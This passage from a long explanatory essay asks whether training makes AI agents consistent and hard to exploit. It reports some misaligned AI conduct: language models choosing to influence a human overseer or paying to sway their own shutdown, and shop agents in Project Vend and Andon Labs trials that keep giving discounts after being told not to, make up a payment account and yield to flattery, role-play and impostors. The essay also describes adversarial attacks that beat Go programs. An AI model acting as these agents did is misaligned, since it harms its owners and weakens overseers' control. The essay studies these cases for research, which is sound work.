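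Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the predictions of a Bayesian model, which updates its probabilities correctly as evidence comes in. Andrews reports that this greatly improved the language models' performance and that the improvement carried over to new tasks. Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced another inconsistency in models' forecasts by penalising it directly during training.

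These experiments show that developers can train for consistency, but the question is whether it comes from training for something else. The closest evidence that it does is a 2025 experiment in which Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for accurate forecasts, but not for consistency. According to Andrews, the models' forecasts still became harder to exploit through arbitrage. This is weaker evidence about choices between laptops or job offers because, unlike forecasts, those choices often have no right answer.

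### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy trained models against a simulated bettor. The paper has a single author and no peer review, so its results need independent confirmation. But it describes the most direct test so far of whether having an exploiter present during training makes a difference.

It starts with a proof that perfect next-token prediction can leave a model exploitable. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a statement and half deny it. Writers who assert it produce 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the informal ones. A model that has learned this perfectly will give the statement a probability of 60% when asked formally and 40% when asked informally. A bettor can sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true for 60 cents in a formal chat, then buy an identical ticket from it for 40 cents in an informal chat. The payouts cancel, so the bettor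 keeps 20 cents whether or not the statement is true. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't help, because both predictions are already correct.

One could object that the model is right to use style as evidence, since style does indicate what a writer believes. Dragonevskiy replies that this is true of the training text, but a user can ask in any style, so the style of a question is not evidence of whether the statement is true. The reply is convincing when the bettor chooses the style.

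The training method has four steps:

1. A program generates statements with known logical relationships. Some are paired with their negations, and some appear in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.
2. The program reads the model's probability for each statement from the first token of its answer.
3. It calculates the best guaranteed profit for a bettor who can combine only two prices at a time. This limit keeps the calculation fast, because checking a large set of beliefs for every possible inconsistency can take an impractical amount of time.
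4. It adds the profit to the model's loss, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

If a model assigns probability *p* to a statement and *p*′ to its negation, the bettor's profit per unit staked is |*p* + *p*′ − 1| / 2. For example, a model that assigns 70% and 50% will pay a total of 60 cents for half a ticket on each. Exactly one of the half-tickets pays out 50 cents, so the bettor keeps 10 cents. If *p* and *p*′ are instead the model's probabilities for the same statement in two formats, the profit is |*p* − *p*′| / 2.

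In the first experiment, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to answer factual questions while reducing the bettor's profit. The median profit on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs failed. In some cases the model gave every statement a probability of 50%. In others it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. A bettor can't make a guaranteed profit from either, so training that only punishes exploitable beliefs can produce a model whose probabilities are useless to its owner.

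The next experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities. The full loss was

*L* = task loss + 0.3 × profit + 0.5 × (*p* − *t*)²,

where *t* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and the last term applies only to statements whose truth is known. These are the average results on new questions, with ten training runs for each method:

| Measure | Before training | Factual task only | Task, bettor and accuracy penalty |
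|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor's profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Bettor's profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit on three-part orderings, which the training bettor never used | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Questions needing a chain of comparisons answered correctly | 73% | 94% | 91% |

The model trained against the bettor became much harder to exploit, with no clear loss of accuracy. The improvement also extended to orderings, such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C". Eight of the ten runs were stable, the minimum Dragonevskiy had set beforehand.

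The column for the factual task alone is at least as important, because it shows that this training made the model much more accurate without making its beliefs more consistent. The profit on orderings rose more than fivefold, though it was still small. The profit on negations also rose, but this could be chance, since the runs varied a lot. This is direct evidence that a model can become more competent at a task without becoming more consistent.

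This result doesn't contradict the forecasting result of Chandak and colleagues, because the training signals differ. Forecasting rewards a model for giving uncertain events the right probabilities, while a factual quiz rewards it for confidence in known answers. A model can learn the quiz answers without learning to give matching answers to other versions of the same questions.

To separate the effects of the two penalties, Dragonevskiy trained the model with the accuracy penalty but without the bettor. The profit on negations fell to 0.118, so the accuracy penalty accounts for some of that improvement. The profit across formats was 0.137, no better than after training on the task alone, so the improvement across formats came from the bettor.

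In the main experiment, the program was told which bets to check. Dragonevskiy also tried a small neural network that had to learn this, which is closer to the situation of a real dealer, who has to search for an agent's weaknesses. The network divided its stake among four real betting opportunities and four worthless ones, with no labels to distinguish them. By the end of training, it was putting 75% of its stake on the real ones, and the language model had become about as hard to exploit as in the main experiment.

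The method was less reliable on a larger model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the profit on negations fell from 0.118 to nearly zero and the profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, but one of four runs ended with accuracy near chance. This did not happen in four further runs with different penalty weights. The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family, where the profit on a form of negation not used in training was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a model trained only on the task.

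All of these tests use short statements built from templates, and the profits are calculated from the model's probabilities. Low profit can also be a sign of overconfidence. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0% or 100%, which makes many consistency checks easy to pass. Because the bettor targeted beliefs rather than preferences, the results don't show whether the same training would remove a preference cycle.

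### Rewarding an agent for leaving options unranked

Training can also make an agent violate the axioms. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried to train the kind of agent Thornley had proposed, which has preferences between runs of the same length but none between an early shutdown and a late one. Such an agent violates completeness, but it needn't be exploitable if it never takes an option worse than one it has refused.

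The experiment tested the idea in a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves around a small grid of squares. The grid contains walls, coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and a button. The game ends after four steps unless the agent reaches the button, which adds four more. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in the short game and 3 in the long one.

The agent plays the same grid many times in a row without any memory of its previous runs. In run number *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns a reward of

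λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) · *c*/*m*.

Here *N* is the number of earlier runs of the length the agent has now chosen, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m* makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same before the discount.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent's first two runs were both long. In the third run, (*i* − 1)/*k* is 1. Another long run has *N* = 2, so its reward is multiplied by 0.9. A short run has *N* = 0, so its reward is multiplied by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. The agent earns more by choosing the length it has chosen less often, but it can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier choices. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as possible in a run of that length.

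Each agent gets two scores, usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the average share the agent collects of the coin value available at the length it chose. Neutrality is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the agent chooses each length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to neural networks trained with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. It used 976 grids for training and 200 with different designs for testing. A later version of the paper applied the reward to two language models, using written choices between short and long runs. The table compares agents trained with the special reward to agents trained on the ordinary value of the coins. For the language models, it compares each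 model before and after training with the special reward.

| Agent and test | Usefulness without the special reward | Usefulness with it | Neutrality without it | Neutrality with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one grid | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, new types of task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
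| Llama-3.1-8B, new types of task | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The pattern carried over to new tasks, and the neural networks did better on new grids than networks trained with the ordinary reward. The ordinary networks had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random stops networks from fitting those grids too closely.

The language model in the first version of the experiment divided its choices almost evenly between short and long runs across prompts with many different coin values. Within the length it chose, it always took the more valuable coin. This is what we would expect if its preferences were incomplete. An agent that regarded the two lengths as exactly equal would choose whichever length offered a slightly better coin.

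The usefulness score doesn't count the coin value an agent gives up by sometimes choosing the less valuable kind of run. In the simple grid, an agent that follows the ideal policy collects a coin worth 2 half the time and a coin worth 3 half the time, for an average of 2.5, while an agent that always presses the button averages 3. So the experiments show that an agent can become good at each kind of run while leaving the two kinds unranked, but they don't show that it will achieve as much overall as an agent that ranks them.

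### What the trained models do when influence has a price

An agent that doesn't rank short and long runs against each other might still spend resources to make one of them more likely. Thornley and colleagues compare this to freely deciding to toss a coin and then paying to bias it. They expect the rest of an advanced agent's training to remove such wasteful behaviour. Their proposal therefore relies on a form of the selection argument, in which training is supposed to remove this wasteful combination of choices but leave the incomplete preferences in place.

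The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this with choices that the models hadn't seen in training. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent has a 50% chance of a long run and will score 10 in a short run or 20 in a long one. It can raise the chance of a long run to 90%, but it will then score 9 or 19. Its average score would rise from 15 to 18, although it would do worse in a run of either length. An agent with the intended preferences should refuse.

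After training, the average probability of paying for influence fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. If training had only made the models choose more randomly, both figures would have moved towards 50%, so randomness can't explain the result. It could explain an earlier result from Cullen and colleagues, in which the share of cases where a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer fell from 91% to 47% after training.

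The models also faced cases in which influencing shutdown raised both the average score and the score for each length. Qwen favoured the better option. Llama remained reluctant to take it, even though the alternative was dominated, meaning worse by every measure in the prompt. The training that produced this reluctance was supposed to leave the model's other preferences intact. Incomplete preferences don't require such mistakes, but a model trained to have them may learn a cruder rule, such as avoiding anything that affects shutdown.

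### Whether the pattern would last

One objection is that agents trained with the special reward keep choosing at random because that reward favours it, so their behaviour doesn't show that incomplete preferences would survive ordinary training. The results from agents trained with ordinary rewards support this objection. The simple agents all started by moving at random, but those trained on the ordinary value of the coins soon pressed the button almost every time.

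A short calculation suggests that ordinary training would change a neutral agent quickly. Suppose an agent chooses the long run with probability *p*, which is the sigmoid of an adjustable number, and a long run pays *d* more than a short one. The push towards long runs is then *d* · *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 0.5, the value that the special reward produces. This push comes from the larger coins that the agent passes up, as in Wentworth and Lorell's argument about committees that miss free gains, so it doesn't require anyone to exploit the agent.

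Thornley and colleagues also tested whether the pattern holds when the coins are no longer adjusted to make the two lengths equally rewarding. They kept the discount for repetition and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, which means that the agents still chose the less common length at least 11% of the time. The discount therefore works without perfectly balanced rewards, but the experiment doesn't show what happens once the discount is removed.

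To answer the objection, researchers could switch a neutral agent to an ordinary reward and record how quickly its neutrality falls. They could also try rewards that never favour one length over the other, since these would not directly discourage neutrality. The same test would be useful for models trained against a bettor, because ordinary factual training made Dragonevskiy's model slightly less consistent in some respects. A developer who trained for consistency early on might therefore lose part of the benefit later.

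### The experiment that would test the claim

None of these studies trains agents of increasing capability, some with exploiters present and some without, and then tests both groups on new money pumps. Dragonevskiy comes closest, but his bettor exploits the models' probabilities, not their preferences, and the models answer short questions instead of trading. The agents in the shutdown experiments have preferences that researchers can test, but nobody tries to exploit those preferences for profit.

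A suitable experiment would train models of several sizes on the same long tasks. In half of the training runs, a dealer would try to profit from any preference cycles it found. Afterwards, a different dealer would offer every agent a series of trades with unfamiliar goods and wording, and the researchers would record how much each agent lost. They would also need to check that the agents still accepted good trades, because an agent could avoid exploitation by refusing every trade, which would make it useless.

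If larger agents lost less even when they had never met a dealer in training, that would support the argument that competence across varied tasks makes agents consistent in general. If only the agents trained with a dealer improved, developers would have to train for this protection deliberately. If those agents resisted the familiar dealer but lost money to the new one, they would have learned to recognise the familiar dealer's tricks while keeping the preferences that made them exploitable.

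## Strong game players that a trained opponent still beats

Researchers have run something close to this experiment on game-playing programs. These programs train by competing, so a loss directly lowers their score, and researchers can count the losses exactly. Some of them play far better than any person. If training for capability removes exploitable weaknesses, it should have done so in these programs.

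### Counting what a strategy can lose

In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is what a player gets on average when both sides play perfectly. The game exploitability of a fixed strategy is how much more than that value an opponent gets by playing the best response to it.

If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, the value of the game is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, a gain of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock would gain nothing and always playing scissors would lose 0.1, so the player's game exploitability is 0.1. A player who picks each option a third of the time has a game exploitability of zero.

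A strategy can make money and still be highly exploitable. Against this player, always playing paper earns 0.1 per game on average, while choosing at random earns nothing. But an opponent who knows about the habit can play scissors and win every game, so the game exploitability of always playing paper is 1. A training signal that counts only winnings against this player would favour paper.

Go is too large for anyone to compute the best response to a strong program. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 board, surrounding territory and capturing each other's stones, and there are about 10¹⁷² possible positions. But any opponent that reliably beats a program sets a minimum for that program's game exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often, an opponent that wins 97% of games gains 0.94 per game, out of a possible 1.

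### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program with a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move it searches ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. It learned mainly by playing against itself (self-play). Its training took over 15,000 GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics chip running for a day).

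Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent only to beat KataGo:

1. The opponent started with random weights and played against a copy of KataGo that didn't change. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.
2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
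4. It first faced an early version of KataGo that didn't search. Once it was winning often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first opponent trained against KataGo used about 0.1% of KataGo's training computation and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing when that would end the game with KataGo behind. When the researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

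Repeating the training against this patched version of KataGo produced an opponent that exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. Training this opponent took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

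These are its results against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Searching more helps, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

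The opponent plays badly, and amateurs beat it. Its strategy works only against a player that doesn't see that the ring is in danger, which most people notice. The opponent also beat a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through training, so the remaining three-quarters made the program much stronger but didn't remove this weakness.

Other Go programs share the weakness. The opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never trained against. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an enormous head start. Other people have used the same kind of attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

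In *Approximate exploitability* (2020), Timbers and colleagues trained opponents in a similar way against a copy of AlphaZero, the program on which KataGo's training method is based. Wang and colleagues report that the Timbers team's opponent won 65% of games when AlphaZero used 800 visits.

The ring attack had to be found only once, and after that a person could use it without a computer. The initial search may have been a barrier, since few people would spend thousands of GPU days to win at Go. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used these weaknesses before their work.

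### Defences that stop the attacks they trained on

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started about one in 1,250 self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of its 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, with about half as much computation as its original training had used. It then won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

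Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected Go to be one of the easier places to fix such a problem, because an attacker can make only legal moves and a program need not get worse at ordinary play to become safer. They tested three defences.

The first defense was the developer's own, which had grown to cover more positions. The December 2023 network never lost to the original opponent, but it lost to a new version of the ring attack. A second new opponent found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. The developer added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, but Tseng and colleagues beat the May 2024 network with a larger ring.

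For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and its opponent in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself, and then the opponent trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat each opponent it had trained against in more than 95% of games when given enough search. But the ninth opponent, which KataGo hadn't yet trained against, still found a ring attack that worked, and so did a separate opponent that had taken no part in the nine rounds.

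The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer suspected that the network had learned a local way of judging whether stones were safe, and that this method failed for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program played at the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness. Even the original opponent, which had never faced the new program, won 2.5% of games against it when the program used 512 visits.

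| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth opponent | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate opponent | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
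| Transformer program | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the first attack in the table won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separate opponent in the nine-round experiment used less than 5% as much computation as the program it attacked, but it was nearly useless against deeper search.

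The programs learned defences that were too specific. A person can barely tell the different ring attacks apart and would defend against them all in much the same way, but a program that had learned to stop one could still lose to the next. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence, so more efficient ways of finding them would help.

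The design of the network may still matter, despite the transformer result. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers defended better against the ring attack than a purely convolutional one. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, KataGo has since adopted transformers, and the new network misreads complicated fights less often. That is a gain in ordinary strength, and only new attacks could show whether the program is also harder to exploit.

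### The best human player against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He won by ordinary play. In the second game he cut a large KataGo group in two and won the resulting fight, and in the third he focused on securing territory. KataGo could reportedly consider 26,000 variations within its 20-second limit, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

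The result suggests that the gap between KataGo and the best humans is smaller than many experts had thought. Some had expected a human to need a handicap of as many as six stones. But Shin said before the match that beating an AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Afterwards, he wasn't confident that he could keep winning with a two-stone handicap.

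The expert who used the ring attack could beat KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. The two results involve different versions of KataGo and different playing conditions, so comparing them doesn't measure the weakness exactly. Still, knowing about the ring attack seems to have helped far more against KataGo than being the best player in the world.

### Why self-play can miss a weakness

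In self-play, the same network plays both sides. If it wrongly treats a large ring as safe, the side that owns the ring won't protect it, and the other side won't try to capture it. The mistake rarely causes a loss, so training does little to correct it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness for a similar reason, though they haven't shown that it is.

Self-play can also fail because beating the latest version of a player doesn't guarantee beating anyone else. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that the results of any symmetric zero-sum game can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a rating *f*, and player *v*'s score against player *w* is *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*). In the cyclic part, each player's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses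 to others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The opponent that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, which can happen when results depend on style as well as rating. Suppose a player's score is her rating minus her opponent's, plus 1 if her style beats the opponent's and minus 1 if it loses to it. A player rated 0 whose style beats that of a player rated 0.9 wins by 0.1, but she loses to an amateur rated 0.3 with the same style as hers.

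Self-play works well when a game is mostly transitive, because a version that beats its predecessor will beat weaker players too. It fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a program that plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version always beats the last, but the program never gets any better.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods that train against a whole collection of earlier players. One of their games was Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide ten coins among three areas and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. The final player from self-play did worst, partly because it had to compete alone against collections. When the researchers kept every version that self-play produced, that collection slightly outperformed two of the other three methods at Blotto.

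Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles, in which styles of play beat each other in a circle, become less important as players improve. They liken the games people enjoy to a spinning top, with many such styles at middling skill but few near the highest level, where the better player usually wins. They tested this in nine games, mostly by generating about 1,000 players per game with different search depths and random choices, and found the expected shape.

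They also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each of which beats the next. In these strategies, each player uses its early stones as a code to identify itself, reads the other player's code, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a fixed table. Nobody would play this way, which fits the claim that the longest cycles lie well below expert level.

If the top is that narrow, a program as strong as KataGo should hardly ever lose to a bad player. Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against a narrow top. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled players that were generally trying to play well or to lose, while the ring attack came from a search for one program's mistakes that took thousands of GPU days. A program can be nearly unbeatable by the opponents it is likely to meet and still lose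 almost every game to one designed to beat it.

### Poker methods that limit the worst case

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a predictable player is easy to take advantage of. Many poker researchers have therefore aimed for a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game of this kind is a strategy with a game exploitability of zero.

A common method is counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays many practice rounds against itself. For each decision, it adds up its "regret", which is how much better each alternative action would have done, and shifts towards the actions with the most regret. It then uses the average of its strategies from all the rounds instead of the latest one.

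If neither side could have gained more than 0.005 per round on average by switching to any one strategy throughout, then no opponent can hold either side's average strategy more than 0.01 per round below the value of the game.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. If a program cycles through rock, paper and scissors for 100 rounds, its latest strategy always loses to the right reply. But its average strategy is 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors, which has a game exploitability of only 0.01.

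Timbers and colleagues note that DeepStack and Libratus, two programs that beat professional poker players, are guaranteed in theory to converge to an equilibrium. But such a guarantee applies only to the game a program solves. No-limit poker, in which players can bet any amount they have, is so large that many earlier programs solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical or allowed only a few bet sizes.

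In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), Lisý and Bowling measured how much poker bots could lose to an opponent that exploits their weaknesses. Their opponent looked only a short way ahead and estimated the value of a hand by assuming that both players would call until the end. A better opponent might win more, so the results are lower bounds on how much the bots could lose.

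In two-player poker, a player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, because they alternate between losing half a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) and a whole one. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives the same figure. The programs that came second and third in the main computer poker competition of 2016 could lose substantially more than this. Those that grouped similar hands together could lose over 3 big blinds per hand, more than four times as much as always folding.

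These programs did well against other programs, but their training had left out most of the bets a real opponent could make. Aiming for equilibrium therefore protects a player only if it covers all or nearly all of the game. Wang and colleagues say that the original regret method is difficult to scale to very large games. They also point to a related approach that has worked in the board game Stratego, whose game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. Such methods might remove the ring weakness, but they would need testing against newly trained opponents.

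### A mistake about the board

KataGo consistently aims to win, and its preferences among winning, drawing and losing don't form a cycle. Wang and colleagues call their attack "cyclic" because the stones form a ring. The players in their experiments also beat each other in a cycle, but no single player has cyclic preferences.

KataGo loses because it misjudges how safe the ring is. If it judged the position correctly, it would protect the ring. Better judgement alone wouldn't break a preference cycle, so the Go results can't show that training leaves such cycles in place.

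These game-playing programs show that training can make a program superhuman without correcting mistakes that rarely come up in training, even when any one of them would lose the game. There is little reason to expect inconsistent preferences to be easier to remove, so a shopping agent that has learned to resist one dealer's tricks may still fall for another's.

Preferences may be harder to correct than weaknesses in game play. KataGo's developer could add ring positions to training and use the game results to correct the program, but a choice between two adequate laptops produces no win or loss to train on.

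Other differences favour the shopping agent. An amateur needs only a short explanation to defend against the ring attack. KataGo can't use advice in words, but a language model can, so its owner could warn it about round trips. The agent can also walk away from a dealer, while KataGo has to keep playing until the game ends. Experiments in which language-model agents trade are needed to show whether these advantages are enough to stop them from losing money.

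## Agents that trade and bargain in markets

Since 2025, companies have let language-model agents run small shops where customers can try to persuade them to give up money. These trials involve real offers and some real losses, which the studies of preferences and probabilities mostly lack. But a loss doesn't show that an agent has inconsistent preferences, because the agent may have been too ready to agree, believed something false, or miscalculated.

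### The first shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that an agent nicknamed Claudius ran for about a month. Claudius used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had instructions to make a profit. It chose what to stock, set the prices and talked over Slack to customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

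The shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and other customers then used the codes to lower their own quoted prices. Claudius also gave away several items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off although they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius praised the point and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

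This reversal may have happened because Claudius tended to agree with whoever was talking to it, which is a simpler explanation than inconsistent preferences. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, which would fit the evidence that human ratings can reward agreement. Someone could exploit such an agent by asking for a discount, without working out a cycle of trades.

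The largest single fall in the shop's value had a different cause. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost, then bought a large number to sell at those prices, which were below cost. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up. Both mistakes came from faulty beliefs. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It missed an easy profit, but nobody exploited it.

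### Paying for credit with credit

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and others close to the industry, with more than 500 users. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. Some agents gave discounts even after being told explicitly not to.

One episode in the report comes close to a money pump. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1 and offered a customer $50 of store credit at that price. A second customer, called Ben in the report, asked for a thousand of these credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit, but raised the figure to $50,000 when Ben told it to do the maths correctly. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit, which left him with almost $49,000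 of credit he hadn't paid for.

The agent valued credit in two incompatible ways. It sold $50 of credit for $1 but accepted credit as payment at face value. On those terms, a customer could have bought $50 of credit for $1, then used it to buy $2,500 of credit, and then $125,000.

Inconsistent prices made the trick possible, but the agent's willingness to sell at a loss was a bigger problem. During the same happy hour, it accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. When an agent will lose money on a single sale, a customer gains little by arranging several sales in a clever order.

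After someone questioned whether the happy hour was affordable, the agent estimated that the goods would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40. It asked Andon Labs for advice and eventually cancelled the orders. Andon Labs also found that reminding agents of their profit goal helped to counteract customers' repeated requests. The agents' choices therefore seem to have depended heavily on the topic of the last few messages. A customer can exploit this by keeping the conversation on generosity and loyalty, and the agent's owner can't always be there to remind it of its goal.

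In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only users' names, so the agent couldn't reliably tell the impostors from the employee. An agent whose preferences satisfied every axiom could have made the same mistake. No order went through, because a person had to approve each purchase.

### Newer models and stricter procedures

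In December 2025, Anthropic published a second report, on phase two of the project. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), as the follow-up is also called, the shop has expanded to New York and London, and weeks in which it lost money have become rare. Anthropic had made many changes at once:

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 | Not measured separately |
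| Stock records that always show what each item cost | Intended to prevent sales at a loss |
| Required research before quoting a price or delivery date | Higher prices and longer waits, both more realistic |
| A second agent acting as chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |
| Firmer written instructions | Fewer unwise discounts |

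Anthropic counts the required research among the most effective changes. The research gave Claudius a fact it had previously lacked when naming a price, so it corrected a false belief but left the agent's readiness to please largely unchanged.

The chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, helped much less than the fall in discounts suggests. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. A refund gives up all the revenue from a sale, not just part of it as a discount does. Anthropic suggests that the business may have become profitable despite Seymour Cash. The agent ran on the same model as Claudius, so it tended to miss the same problems.

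The report doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stronger models. Anthropic kept changing the set-up, and by the end its employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced the losses by itself. To separate the causes, researchers would have to give the old model the new tools and procedures, give the new model the old ones, and send both the same customers. According to the report, Anthropic hadn't trained a model specifically for shopkeeping or added new defences against manipulation, so neither explains the improvement.

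Claudius handled honest customers much better than before, but by Anthropic's account it remained "a mark" for staff who set out to trick it. In a vote on the new chief executive's name, one employee said that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence and ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until someone told them about a 1958 US law banning such contracts, which they either didn't know or didn't recall.

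### Forged board papers

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal tested both versions of Claudius in their own newsroom in late 2025. Their test is a useful check because Anthropic has a commercial interest in how well its models appear to perform, and Andon Labs builds the shops that it evaluates. The reporters had no reason to overstate the agent's performance, though they had their own bias, since a failure makes a better story than a success.

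In the Journal's account, republished by To Vima, the first version used Sonnet 3.7 and followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another invented a company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat, claimed that Claudius was breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and gave it away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in debt.

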